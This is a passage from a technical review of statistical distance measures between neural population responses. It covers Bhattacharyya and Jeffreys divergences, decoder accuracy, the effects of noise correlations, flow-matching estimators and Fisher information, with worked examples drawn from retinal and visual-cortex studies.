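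### Independent Poisson neurons

The Poisson distribution is the simplest model of spike counts whose variance grows with their mean, because its variance equals its mean. *The Burbea-Rao and Bhattacharyya centroids* (2010) gives a formula for the Bhattacharyya distance between any two distributions from the same exponential family, such as two Gaussians or two Poissons. The formula for two Poissons also follows in a few lines from the definition of the distance.

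Let a neuron fire $\lambda_1$ spikes on average for one stimulus and $\lambda_2$ for the other. The Bhattacharyya coefficient is a sum over all possible counts $k$:

$$\begin{aligned}BC&=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\sqrt{\frac{e^{-\lambda_1}\lambda_1^{k}}{k!}\cdot\frac{e^{-\lambda_2}\lambda_2^{k}}{k!}}\\&=e^{-(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/2}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{(\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2})^{k}}{k!}\end{aligned}$$

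The last sum is the series for $e^{\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}$. The exponent is then $-\tfrac12(\lambda_1+\lambda_2-2\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2})$, which is $-\tfrac12(\sqrt{\lambda_1}-\sqrt{\lambda_2})^2$. *Cumulant-free closed-form formulas for some common (dis)similarities between densities* (2020) reaches the same distance by another route, through the geometric mean $\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}$ of the two rates. For independent neurons the coefficients multiply and the distances add, so

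$$B=\frac12\sum_{p}\left(\sqrt{\lambda_{1p}}-\sqrt{\lambda_{2p}}\right)^2$$

This is half the squared Euclidean distance between the square roots of the rates. The rates are expected counts in the recording window, so doubling the window's length doubles this value.

For example, 4 and 9 spikes have square roots 2 and 3, and 64 and 81 spikes have square roots 8 and 9. Both pairs have $B=0.5$, and in both cases the best decoder gets 16% of trials wrong. The plain Euclidean distances are 5 and 17.

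The formula agrees with the earlier advice to take the square root of spike counts, which gives each neuron a noise variance of about 0.25. The squared d-prime of the transformed counts is then four times the squared Euclidean distance, and an eighth of that is the formula for $B$. Kriegeskorte and Wei give a more general transformation for neurons whose variance is some smooth function $g$ of the average $\mu$:

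$$\tilde r=\int^{r}\frac{d\mu}{\sqrt{g(\mu)}}$$

If the standard deviation grows in proportion to the average, for instance, this gives a logarithm instead of a square root.

The Jeffreys divergence for independent Poisson neurons is

$$J=\sum_{p}(\lambda_{1p}-\lambda_{2p})\ln\frac{\lambda_{1p}}{\lambda_{2p}}$$

For the two pairs in the example, $J$ is 4.06 and 4.00, close to $8B=4$. The two measures can differ greatly when a neuron is nearly silent. If one neuron fires 0.1 spikes on average for one stimulus and never fires for the other, $B$ rises by 0.05 but $J$ becomes infinite. This is a practical problem because a neuron with a low rate may easily produce no spikes in the few trials available.

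The Poisson formulas need only the average counts, but they ignore noise correlations, and many neurons are more variable than a Poisson process. The Bhattacharyya version is a squared Euclidean distance, so a researcher can compute the square roots separately in each run and cross-validate them as in the crossnobis distance. This removes most of the bias unless the counts are very low.

### What a separate covariance for each stimulus costs

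Without such a model, each stimulus's covariance has to be estimated from its own trials. Ye and Wei analyzed recordings from mouse visual cortex in which each moving grating appeared 8 to 15 times. They reduced the responses to 70 dimensions, so each covariance matrix has 2,485 distinct entries. With so few trials, the estimated matrix has a determinant of zero, and neither Gaussian formula gives a usable number.

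Even when the trials are numerous enough for a determinant above zero, the plug-in estimate (the formula applied directly to estimated averages and covariances) is too large. Random error makes any two estimated covariances differ, and the covariance term counts every difference as signal. For $n$ trials per stimulus, with $n$ much larger than $P$, this adds about

$$\frac{P(P+1)}{8(n-1)}$$

to the Bhattacharyya distance between two stimuli with identical Gaussian noise. Doubling the number of channels roughly quadruples this bias, whereas it only doubles the bias from errors in the averages.

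The table gives the average estimates for two stimuli with identical response distributions, measured on 10 channels. All three measures equal the squared d-prime when the covariances are equal, so the correct value is 0 for each. The pooled covariance comes from 20 stimuli.

| Trials per stimulus | Squared Mahalanobis, pooled covariance | $8B$, separate covariances | $J$, separate covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
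| 20 | 1.0 | 9.6 | 16.1 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With 50 trials, the estimated Jeffreys divergence between two identical stimuli is about as large as the true divergence for the neuron with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Unequal trial numbers also create false structure here.

Cross-validation can correct the term for the averages but not the covariance term, because that term is not a product of two differences. One remedy is to measure the bias by randomly splitting the trials of one stimulus into two groups and computing the distance between them. The researcher then subtracts this distance from distances between stimuli that use groups of the same size. This correction is approximate, because the bias depends somewhat on how much the true covariances differ, and it wastes half of the trials.

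Reducing the number of dimensions helps more. With 2 channels and 50 trials, the average of $8B$ for identical stimuli is only about 0.2. However, dimensions chosen for their large differences between averages may leave out the directions in which the noise changes. Shrinking each covariance toward the pooled one also lowers the bias, but it hides some of the difference the divergence should measure. With fewer than about 50 trials per stimulus and more than a few dimensions, a pooled covariance is often the better choice even if the noise does differ between stimuli.

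### Divergences between retinal responses

Isolated retinas allow far more repeats than most experiments with behaving animals. In *Retinal metric*, Tkačik, Granot-Atedgi and colleagues (2012) recorded from 100 ganglion cells, the eye's output neurons, in a salamander retina. They showed the same 10-second flicker 626 times and treated each of 961 moments in it as a stimulus. For every pair of moments they computed half the Jeffreys divergence, in bits, which amounts to a dissimilarity matrix with about 460,000 distances.

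Even 626 repeats were too few to measure the response distributions directly, because 100 cells that either fire or stay silent have $2^{100}$ possible patterns. Tkačik and colleagues instead fitted a model with cell-to-cell interactions and used it to compute the divergences. Two coordinates per stimulus captured most of the structure in these distances, and the first closely followed the population's average firing rate. Stimuli that barely drove the cells had almost the same response distributions, even when their brightness changed over time in different ways.

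Tkačik and colleagues also tried to predict the divergences from the stimuli with a quadratic formula that weights differences in brightness the same way for every pair. The best such formula captured only about 20% of the structure. This formula measures distances between stimuli. They did not test how well a Mahalanobis distance between average responses, with a pooled covariance, would have reproduced the matrix.

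Ganmor, Segev and Schneidman (2015), in *A thesaurus for a neural population code*, provide more direct evidence that the noise depends on the stimulus. They showed salamander retinas a 10-second flicker or natural video more than 600 times and analyzed groups of 20 cells in steps of 20 milliseconds. For each of the 500 moments in a video, they compared the variability of the whole group with what would be expected if the cells were independent. Most moments evoked little activity and only weak noise correlations. When the cells fired strongly, the correlations across the group rose sharply, which an average over all moments would hide.

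Their distance compares response patterns instead of stimuli. A pattern $r$, such as "cells 3 and 7 fire and the rest are silent", makes some stimuli more probable than others, and Ganmor and colleagues call two patterns similar if they point to the same stimuli. They fitted a model with each cell's firing rate and each pair's correlation at every moment, which takes 210 parameters per moment. From this they calculated $P(s|r)$, the probability of each stimulus given the pattern. They then compared two patterns with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

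$$D_{JS}=\frac12 KL(p\,\|\,m)+\frac12 KL(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\frac{p+q}{2}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the two distributions over stimuli and $KL$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The result is always finite because each distribution is compared with the average of the two. In bits, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

The patterns fell into clear clusters. With only about 100 clusters, replacing each pattern with its cluster label preserved over 80% of the information about the stimulus, on trials and stimuli not used to compute the distances. Clusters based on the number of cells that differ between two patterns preserved significantly less. Ganmor and colleagues also fitted a quadratic distance, with one weight for each cell and each pair of cells. A single set of weights for all patterns predicted the divergences very poorly, but separate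 weights for each cluster worked well. They conclude that no single, stimulus-independent description of the noise is accurate. This result counts against the Mahalanobis distance with a pooled covariance, which is also a quadratic distance with one set of weights, although the distances in this study are between single responses.

Noise correlations seem to have made little difference to these results. When Ganmor and colleagues repeated the analysis with a model that treated the cells as independent, the clusters preserved a similar amount of information, and decoding of new patterns was only slightly worse. Much of the noise's dependence on the stimulus may therefore lie in each cell's own variability, which the Poisson formulas partly cover. Ganmor and colleagues caution that correlations probably matter more in groups larger than 20 cells. Correcting for sampling bias changed their estimates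 of variability by a few percent at most, but few experiments outside the retina can show a stimulus 600 times.

A reported Bhattacharyya distance may compare estimates of a model's parameters rather than responses. *State-space analysis of an Ising model reveals contributions of pairwise interactions* (2018) fitted a similar model to neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys that saw gratings. It computed the distance between the estimated distributions of the model's parameters for two orientations, which was largest for perpendicular gratings. Such a distance grows as more data make the parameters more certain, even if the responses to the two gratings hardly differ. In this study, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the fitted response models led to the same conclusions.

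### Flow matching as a common framework

Each distance discussed so far has its own formula and estimator. Ye and Wei derive many of them from one model by varying the constraints on what it can learn. They use flow matching, a technique from image and video generation that turns random points from a simple distribution into samples that resemble the data.

The procedure starts with points drawn from a Gaussian with unit variance in every direction. For stimulus $c$, a velocity field $v_c(x,t)$ assigns a speed and direction to each position $x$ at each time $t$ between 0 and 1. This time is unrelated to the time course of the response. To train the field, the algorithm pairs random starting points with recorded responses, draws a path between each pair, and fits the field to the velocities along these paths. Points that follow the trained field from $t=0$ to $t=1$ end up distributed approximately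 like the recorded responses. The distance between two stimuli is the Jeffreys divergence between their fitted distributions.

With a constraint on the velocity field, the fitted distribution can match only some properties of the responses. An important case is

$$v_c(x,t)=\dot\beta_t\,b_c+A_{c,t}\left(x-\beta_t\,b_c\right)$$

where $\beta_t$ rises from 0 to 1 and $\dot\beta_t$ is its rate of change. The vector $b_c$ moves the center of the cloud and the matrix $A_{c,t}$ stretches and turns it. Ye and Wei prove that, with unlimited data and perfect training, the constraints lead to the following distances.

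| What the field may do to the cloud | What the fitted distribution keeps | Resulting distance |
|---|---|---|
| Move it ($A=0$) | The average response | Squared Euclidean |
| Move it by a fixed length ($A=0$) | The direction of the average response | Proportional to cosine distance |
| Move it, and stretch it equally for all stimuli | The average and the pooled covariance | Squared Mahalanobis |
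| Move and stretch it separately for each stimulus | The average and that stimulus's covariance | Gaussian Jeffreys divergence |
| Anything | The whole distribution | Full Jeffreys divergence |

If the moves of fixed length must also sum to zero across neurons, the result is proportional to the correlation distance. For two stimuli a small step $h$ apart, the full Jeffreys divergence is approximately $h^2$ times the Fisher information, which measures sensitivity to very small stimulus changes. If the two fitted distributions must also share a covariance, linear Fisher information, the part that a linear readout can use, replaces Fisher information in this approximation.

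The proofs do not require Gaussian responses, because a constrained field keeps only the means and covariances of the data, whatever their distribution. The link between the distances also does not depend on flow matching. The Jeffreys divergence between two Gaussians with a shared covariance is the squared Mahalanobis distance however the Gaussians were fitted, and Ye and Wei show that maximum likelihood leads to the same results. The framework helps show which assumption separates one distance from the next, but whether it also estimates the distances better has to be tested empirically.

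In a simple test, Ye and Wei simulated Gaussian responses to five stimuli on three channels and estimated six of the distances. Estimates from flow matching came closer to the true matrices as the sample grew, but they were no more accurate than those from standard estimators such as Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage. There is thus no reason to train a neural network for a small set of separate stimuli with roughly Gaussian noise.

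The method did better when the response distribution changed continuously, because its network can share information between neighboring conditions. In one simulation, the means and covariances of two conditions changed over time, with up to 100 dimensions and 80 to 620 trials per condition. The version with a separate $A$ for each condition estimated the Gaussian Jeffreys divergence more accurately than the alternatives at every sample size and dimension tested. In another simulation, each trial had either low or high noise, at levels that changed over time and differed between the conditions. Only the unconstrained version captured this structure, as expected, because the other methods assume a Gaussian.

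The stretching matrix $A$ has as many free entries as a covariance matrix, so Ye and Wei penalize its size and choose the penalty strength using held-out data. A very strong penalty forces $A$ toward zero, which leaves only the movement of the cloud, and the result becomes a Euclidean distance between standardized responses. As with shrinkage, the amount of data can affect the chosen penalty and therefore which distance the method measures.

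The largest test on real data used 32 recordings from mouse visual cortex, one per mouse, with 92 to 373 units each. The mice watched gratings that moved in eight directions at five flicker rates. Ye and Wei counted spikes in 100-millisecond bins, took the square roots of the counts, and estimated how the distances changed over time. Unconstrained flow matching gave the highest average probability to held-out data, and the version with separate covariances did best among the Gaussian methods. The divergences rose sharply when a grating appeared, fell when it disappeared, and were smaller for faster flicker. They were also smaller between gratings that moved in opposite directions than between gratings that moved at right angles.

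Dissimilarity matrices from different moments while the grating was visible had an average correlation of 0.73. Before the grating appeared, the average was 0.055, as expected with no stimuli yet to distinguish. A competing method that smooths averages and covariances over time produced high correlations even before the grating appeared.

In six other recordings, mice saw still gratings, and both kinds of Fisher information were highest near 90 degrees. This suggests that the mice's visual cortex discriminates orientations best near horizontal. Humans and macaques are more sensitive near both horizontal and vertical, but a recent study of mice reported a result like this one.

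Held-out probability measures how well a model describes the responses, not how accurate its distances are, and nobody knows the true distances in real recordings. In the comparison with moving gratings, Ye and Wei also divided individual time bins at random between training and test data, so neighboring bins from the same presentation could be split between the two. Slow fluctuations would then make the test easier, probably most of all for flexible models. Keeping whole presentations together, as they did when training the model on the simulated time series, would be a stricter test.

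The equivalences in the table also hold only for a perfectly trained field, and a network trained on limited data may not learn one. Ye and Wei have so far applied the method only to simulations and recordings from mouse visual cortex, and they leave fMRI, scalp recordings and deep neural networks for future work.

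## Decoder accuracy as a measure of distance

Computing the divergences requires a model of the response distributions. A researcher can avoid building one by training a decoder to tell two stimuli apart and using its accuracy on new responses as the distance between the stimuli.

### Filling the matrix

Suppose an experiment has eight runs, each with several presentations of every stimulus. For each pair of stimuli, the researcher trains a decoder on seven runs, tests it on the eighth, and repeats this until every run has been the test run once. The pair's entry in the matrix is the proportion of all test responses that were classified correctly. With 54 stimuli, there are 1,431 pairs to decode. Chance accuracy is 50%, so subtracting 50% from each entry gives identical stimuli an expected distance of zero.

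The test responses must play no part in training, including the choice of channels. If a researcher picks the voxels that best separate the stimuli in all eight runs, the decoder will perform above chance even on pure noise. When training and test data are kept separate and the stimuli have equal numbers of trials, accuracy for identical stimuli averages 50% however few trials there are, so it lacks the upward bias of uncorrected squared distances.

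### Linear decoders and the optimal rule

Linear discriminant analysis estimates two average responses, $m_1$ and $m_2$, and a shared noise covariance, $S$, from the training trials, then uses them to compute the weights, $w$, of Fisher's linear discriminant. It assigns a response, $r$, to stimulus 1 if the weighted sum $w^{T}r$ is above the value halfway between $w^{T}m_1$ and $w^{T}m_2$.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) finds its weights without estimating a covariance. It looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap, or margin, between the two groups of training responses. Noisy groups overlap, so the usual version lets some responses fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, at a price. It minimizes

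$$\frac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_i\max\left(0,\;1-y_i(w^{T}r_i+b)\right)$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for one stimulus and −1 for the other, $b$ sets the threshold, and $C$ sets the price. Responses far from the boundary on the correct side add nothing to the sum, so only the difficult ones shape the decoder. Its accuracy usually rises with d-prime, but no exact formula connects the two.

The Bayes-optimal decoder chooses the stimulus that makes the response more probable. Das and Geisler (2020), in *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures*, give the rule for Gaussian responses. For two equally frequent stimuli, it chooses stimulus 1 if

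$$\begin{aligned}\ell(r)={}&\tfrac12(r-\mu_2)^{T}\Sigma_2^{-1}(r-\mu_2)\\&-\tfrac12(r-\mu_1)^{T}\Sigma_1^{-1}(r-\mu_1)+\tfrac12\ln\frac{|\Sigma_2|}{|\Sigma_1|}\end{aligned}$$

is above zero. The first two terms compare how far the response lies from each average, in units of that stimulus's own noise. The last term allows for the fact that a noisier distribution is spread more thinly. If the covariances are equal, the squared terms in $r$ cancel and the rule becomes linear. Otherwise it is quadratic, and its boundary is a curve such as an ellipse or a hyperbola.

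Nielsen notes that no general formula is known for the error rate of the quadratic rule, although the Bhattacharyya coefficient bounds it. But $\ell(r)$ is a single number, distributed as a weighted sum of squared Gaussian variables plus a Gaussian one. Das and Geisler's software integrates this distribution numerically, which gives the error rate to high precision in any number of dimensions.

### What a linear readout misses

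For the earlier neuron with equal averages and standard deviations of 1 and 3, the optimal rule has two thresholds, 1.57 on either side of the average. It is right on 88% of trials with the quieter stimulus and 60% with the noisier one, or 74% overall. A linear decoder has only one threshold, so it reaches at most 62%, with the threshold 1.57 to one side of the average, and misses large deviations on the other side. Linear discriminant analysis puts its threshold midway between the averages and gets 50%.

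The 12 points between 74% and 62% measure information in the scatter of the responses that no linear readout can use. The 12 points between 62% and 50% do not prove that the average responses differ, because a linear decoder with an adjustable threshold can beat chance even when the averages are identical.

The gap can be far larger in a population. In the earlier example of 100 independent neurons, each had variance 1 for one stimulus and 1.5 for the other, and the optimal decoder was right about 92% of the time. Every weighted sum of these neurons has the same variance ratio of 1.5, so the best linear decoder does no better with 100 neurons than with one, and its accuracy is 52%. The optimal decoder squares each neuron's deviation before adding, so its accuracy improves as neurons are added.

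A researcher can train a quadratic and a linear decoder on the same pair of stimuli and compare them. If the quadratic decoder does better on new trials, the noise carries information about the stimulus. The reverse result is hard to interpret, because the quadratic decoder has to estimate a separate covariance matrix for each stimulus and can do worse just because there are too few trials.

Das and Geisler also convert the best possible accuracy into a distance, which they call the Bayes discriminability index:

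$$d'_b=2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{best accuracy})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The index is the d-prime that two stimuli with equal Gaussian noise would need for the same accuracy. It is 1.30 for the neuron above, where a Mahalanobis distance is zero. For a single neuron with unequal variances, the Mahalanobis distance based on the average of the two variances is always smaller than the index. When the mean responses are far apart, it is 11% smaller for standard deviations of 1 and 3, and the difference approaches 29% as the standard deviations become more unequal. In more dimensions the Mahalanobis distance is usually smaller too, though Das and Geisler found exceptions. Like the Bhattacharyya distance, the index violates the triangle inequality.

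### Saturation, steps and small training sets

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so it hardly rises with distance once two stimuli are easy to tell apart. In the two-neuron example, A and C have a d-prime of 4.47 and a best accuracy of 98.7%, while a pair with a d-prime of 6 has a best accuracy of 99.9%. With 40 test trials per pair, an optimal decoder makes no errors on the first pair in 60% of experiments and on the second in 95%. Both pairs therefore score 100% in more than half of experiments. The researcher would need about 430 test trials per pair for the difference in accuracy to be twice its standard error.

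With 40 trials, accuracy also changes in steps of 2.5 percentage points. Near 100%, these steps correspond to large changes in d-prime, which is 3.3 for 38 correct trials, 3.9 for 39, and infinite for 40. Many pairs get the same score, and these ties are a problem for a rank correlation between matrices. In the middle of the range, random error is the main limit. At a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error from 40 trials is nearly 7 percentage points.

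A decoder with little training data falls below the optimum because its weights contain errors. Suppose the noise is already white, with a known covariance, so that only the averages have to be estimated. With $P$ channels and $n$ training trials per stimulus, the expected accuracy is approximately

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d'^2}{2\sqrt{d'^2+2P/n}}\right)$$

With 100 channels and a d-prime of 2, the best possible accuracy is 84%. If the covariance is known, linear discriminant analysis reaches about 70% after 20 training trials of each stimulus and about 61% after 5. Having to estimate the covariance would lower both figures. Unequal trial numbers therefore create false structure, because stimuli with fewer repeats look harder to tell apart. Uncorrected squared distances have the opposite bias and make those stimuli look easier to tell apart.

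### Continuous measures

A decoder computes a continuous score for each response before it makes its choice, and accuracy discards everything except the side of the threshold on which the score falls. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* introduced a measure that keeps the score, the linear discriminant t-value. The researcher splits the data into halves A and B, finds the weights $w_A$ of the linear discriminant in half A, and applies them to half B:

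$$t=\frac{w_A^{T}(m_{1B}-m_{2B})}{\sqrt{w_A^{T}S_B\,w_A\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

The numerator is the gap between the two average scores in half B, and the denominator is the standard error of that gap. If the stimuli evoke the same responses, the ratio scatters symmetrically around zero. The numerator alone is the linear discriminant contrast, also called the crossnobis distance.

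The t-value does not saturate. With ideal weights and 20 test trials of each stimulus, the pairs with d-primes of 4.47 and 6 have t-values of about 14 and 19. Despite random error, the t-values are in the right order in about 94% of experiments. Accuracy on the same 40 trials gives the right order in only 38% of experiments and a tie in most of the others.

*Inferring exemplar discriminability in brain representations* (Nili, Walther and colleagues, 2020) compared statistical tests for whether a brain region distinguishes images within one category, using simulations and fMRI data from 17 people. Tests based on average t-values or Mahalanobis distances were substantially more powerful than the usual test, which uses correlation distances. The tests were designed to detect any discriminability at all, so this result does not show that t-values rank the pairs of images correctly.

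The t-value grows with the square root of the number of test trials, so a pair with four times as many trials gets twice the value for the same d-prime. Dividing by each pair's own standard error also makes it hard to compare differences between distances. *Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network* used the linear discriminant contrast for this reason. The contrast is also more practical than accuracy, as *Prospective motion correction improves the sensitivity of fMRI pattern decoding* points out, because it needs only one estimated pattern per stimulus in each part of the data, whereas accuracy needs many separate patterns to classify. Researchers who prefer an SVM can average the signed distance of the test patterns from the boundary, counting the distances of misclassified patterns as negative, as *Default mode network activation at task switches reflects mental task-set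 structure* did.

### Decoders that ignore noise correlations

Some decoders treat the noise of each channel as independent so that the covariances don't have to be estimated. Such a decoder can be less accurate on a population than on a single neuron from it. Suppose two neurons have unit noise variance and a noise correlation of 0.8, and a stimulus raises the first neuron's average response by 2 and the second's by 1. A decoder that ignores the correlation weights them 2 to 1. The stimulus then raises its average output by 5, the noise variance of the output is 4 + 1 + 2 × 2 × 0.8 = 8.2, and d-prime is 5/√8.2 ≈ 1.75. The first neuron alone gives a d-prime of 2. The best decoder subtracts half of the second neuron's response from the first's, although the stimulus excites both, and reaches a d-prime of 2.24.

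Ruda, Zylberberg and Field (2020), in *Ignoring correlated activity causes a failure of retinal population codes*, found this effect in real neurons. They recorded from ganglion cells in isolated rat retinas while showing a flickering checkerboard at a daylight level and at a moonlight level 10,000 times dimmer. Noise correlations were stronger in dim light and extended over longer distances. For each small group of neighboring cells, the researchers fitted two models of how the checkerboard produces spikes, one in which each cell responded independently and another in which a spike in one cell could change its neighbors' firing. They then inverted each model to estimate the brightness of one square over six successive frames.

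For one cell type, OFF brisk transient, the model with correlations recovered 22% more information than the independent model in daylight and 105% more in moonlight. In 83% of groups in moonlight, the independent model of the whole group did worse than a model of the central cell alone, which provided 75% more information on average. Ruda and colleagues explain that when many neighboring cells fire together, a decoder that assumes independence treats each cell as separate evidence of a darker stimulus and overestimates the change. With strong noise correlations, much of the joint firing is a shared fluctuation.

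A second cell type, OFF brisk sustained, had much weaker correlations, and modeling them added only 3% in daylight and 4% in moonlight. This variation may help explain why Ganmor and colleagues lost so little when they treated salamander cells as independent. The exact percentages depend on the fitted models, which explained just under 60% of the variance in firing rates. But one cell also sometimes outperformed the group in simpler simulations with linear decoders, so the effect does not depend on the details of the models.

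Ruda and colleagues do not claim that the brain inverts such a model, and nobody knows how much the brain areas that receive retinal signals correct for correlated noise. A matrix from a decoder that ignores correlations describes what a brain area that also ignores them could distinguish. In dim light, it could differ greatly from a matrix based on the full noise covariance.

### Correlations that nearly eliminate errors

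*High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons* (Azeredo da Silveira and Berry, 2014) addresses the separate question of how well the best decoder would do if the neurons themselves had different noise correlations. Its model has two pools of $N/2$ neurons, and each neuron either fires once or stays silent in a short time window. Neurons in the first pool fire with probability $p$ for one stimulus and $q$ for the other, and these probabilities are swapped for the second pool. The correlations do not depend on the stimulus.

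A good decoder subtracts the number of active neurons in one pool from the number in the other. Fluctuations that the two pools share cancel, while fluctuations within a single pool do not. If $p=1-q$, the variances that Azeredo da Silveira and Berry derive give

$$d'^2=\frac{2N(p-q)^2}{p(1-p)\left[2(1-c_w)+N(c_w-c_a)\right]}$$

where $c_w$ is the noise correlation within each pool and $c_a$ is the correlation across pools. The population size multiplies the difference between the correlations, so small values can matter a great deal. The table shows error rates for 100 neurons with firing probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, using a Gaussian approximation.

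| Correlation within pools | Correlation across pools | d-prime | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.1 | 2.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.1 | 2.0% |
| 0.028 | 0.01 | 3.0 | 6.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 5.8 | 0.18% |
| 0.01 | 0.028 | 13.6 | 5 in a trillion |

Azeredo da Silveira and Berry calculated that correlations between about 0.01 and 0.03 cut the error rate by a factor of more than $10^{20}$ in populations of fewer than 100 neurons. Populations of 8 to 20 neurons reached negligible error rates with correlations of up to about 0.3. Random variation between neurons in firing probability and correlation lowered the error further in every case they simulated.

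The largest effects depend on fine tuning, as the last two rows of the table show. Lowering the correlation across pools from 0.028 to 0.02 raises the error rate by a factor of more than 300 million, and raising it slightly above 0.0298 makes the covariance impossible. Azeredo da Silveira and Berry call this limit "lock-in", where the noise vanishes along the direction that separates the stimuli. No single pair of neurons looks unusual near the limit, so ordinary reports of pairwise correlations cannot rule it out. But the model does not show that real populations are close to it. Decoder accuracy would be a poor test, since 40 test trials cannot distinguish an error rate of 0.18% from zero. Estimating the noise variance along the line between the averages would be more informative.

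### Ranking similarity measures by a classifier's confusions

Bobadilla-Suarez, Ahlheim and colleagues (2019), in *Measures of Neural Similarity*, used decoder accuracy as a standard for judging other measures of similarity. They reasoned that two similar patterns of brain activity should be easy to confuse, so a good measure should give high similarity to the pairs that a classifier often confuses. Their wider aim was to find out which measure the brain uses.

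They analyzed two existing fMRI datasets. In one, 20 people categorized 16 geometric shapes, with 18 presentations of each. In the other, 14 people judged the sizes of objects in 54 photographs, with 32 presentations of each. A linear SVM was the most accurate of three classifiers on both datasets, so they trained one for every pair of stimuli in each brain region and kept the 12 regions with the best decoding, all in visual cortex. Average pairwise accuracy was 59% for the shapes and 78% for the photographs. They used separate data to choose the best number of voxels for each similarity measure, then computed the rank correlation between that measure and the pairwise accuracies.

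The z-values in the table compare each measure with the Pearson correlation, the common default. A positive value means the measure matched the classifier better than the Pearson correlation did. The Minkowski distances use a larger exponent than the Euclidean distance, which uses 2, and so give more weight to the voxels with the largest differences.

| Measure | Shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
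| Mahalanobis, covariance with shrinkage | Not significant | 11.3 |
| Mahalanobis, covariance without shrinkage | −3.2 | 10.3 |
| Mahalanobis, variances only | 8.8 | −7.6 |
| Euclidean | 12.1 | −5.2 |
| Minkowski, exponent 5 | 12.6 | Not significant |
| Minkowski, exponent 50 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| Sum of absolute differences | 10.5 | −10.4 |
| Cosine | 4.5 | −22.8 |
| Dot product | 4.1 | −29.5 |
| Bhattacharyya, covariances with shrinkage | Not significant | Not significant |

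The 12 regions ranked the measures almost identically within each dataset, with average correlations of 0.95 and 0.96 between regions. But the rankings from the two datasets were slightly negatively correlated (−0.27). Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the Euclidean distance suited the shapes because they varied along a few separate dimensions, such as color and size, while photographs differ in more complicated ways.

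A simpler explanation is the amount of data. The photographs provided about 1,700 responses for estimating a covariance and the shapes fewer than 300, and of the measures, the Mahalanobis distance depends most on a good estimate. A shortage of data probably also worsened the results for the Bhattacharyya distance, which requires a separate covariance for each stimulus, estimated from at most 32 presentations. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues dropped two other versions of the Bhattacharyya distance because their correlations with the classifier were practically zero. One of these used only the variances, so covariance matrices without an inverse cannot fully explain the poor results. These results are therefore weak evidence against the Bhattacharyya distance as a measure of discriminability.

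### Is the comparison circular?

One objection is that the method favors whichever measure most resembles the classifier. When the Gaussian noise is the same for every stimulus, the Mahalanobis distance is the separation that the best linear decoder achieves. Its success on the photographs could therefore follow from the mathematics of linear decoding, without being evidence of how the brain compares patterns.

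Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues reply that similarity and classification are different operations, since a classifier needs training on particular stimuli while a similarity measure applies to any two patterns. They add that the same classifier performed best on both datasets, but the best similarity measures differed. Measures based on the angle between patterns, such as the Pearson correlation, did not perform best, although an SVM's internal use of the dot product might be expected to favor them.

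The first reply does not answer the objection, since two different operations can still rank the pairs in the same order. The second shows that the classifier alone does not determine the outcome, but the classifier and the quality of the data could still determine it together. An SVM's weights depend on how many training responses influence the boundary, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues used a setting at which at least half do. If all did, the weights would point along the difference between the average responses, as they do for a Euclidean readout. The setting could therefore have favored the Euclidean distance where the stimuli were hard to separate, as the shapes were.

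Their best evidence comes from a test that uses no classifier. In each of 8,640 triplets of photographs, one of two images matched a third in shape, and a measure scored a point if it rated the matching image as more similar. Across 14 measures, the scores correlated at 0.63 with the earlier ranking, and the Mahalanobis distances did best again. Excluding the matching pairs from the earlier ranking left the correlation at 0.63. The ranking therefore carries over to another criterion, but the test used the same people, regions and responses. A measure that handles the noise in these recordings well should do well on both tests, whether or not the brain uses anything like it. Several of the 14 measures are close variants of each other, so the reported p-value of 0.017 overstates the evidence.

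The objection matters less to a researcher who only wants distances that reflect discriminability, because such distances should agree with a good decoder. The weak point is then the measured decoder accuracy. Each pair of shapes had only 36 test responses, so its accuracy has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, nearly as large as the average advantage over chance. The choice of classifier matters too. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues report that the SVM's confusions had an average correlation with those of a Gaussian classifier that ignores covariances of only 0.47 for the shapes and 0.35 for the photographs. They acknowledge that the classifier could bias the results and recommend repeating the comparison when better classifiers appear.

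## Measuring how well nearby stimuli can be told apart

When a stimulus varies continuously, like the orientation of an edge, Fisher information measures how well an observer could detect a small change around each stimulus value from the population response.

### Fisher information and d-prime

Let $\theta$ be the stimulus value and $p(r|\theta)$ the distribution of the population response. Fisher information is the average squared slope of the log-probability:

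$$J(\theta)=\mathrm{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ln p(r|\theta)}{\partial\theta}\right)^2\right]$$

The Fisher information $J$ is large if a small change in the stimulus makes the observed responses much more or much less probable. If an observer's estimates of the stimulus are right on average, their variance is at least $1/J$ (the Cramér-Rao bound). For example, if $J$ is 4 per square degree, the standard deviation of the estimates is at least half a degree.

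Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations*, work with linear Fisher information, the part that a weighted sum of the responses can extract:

$$I(\theta)=f'(\theta)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}f'(\theta)$$

Here $f'(\theta)$ lists the slopes of the neurons' average responses, in spikes per degree for instance. If two stimuli differ by a small amount $\delta\theta$, their average responses differ by about $f'\,\delta\theta$. Putting this into the formula for d-prime gives

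$$d'^2\approx\delta\theta^2\,f'^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}f'=\delta\theta^2\,I$$

so linear Fisher information is the squared d-prime divided by the squared stimulus change, in the limit of a very small change.

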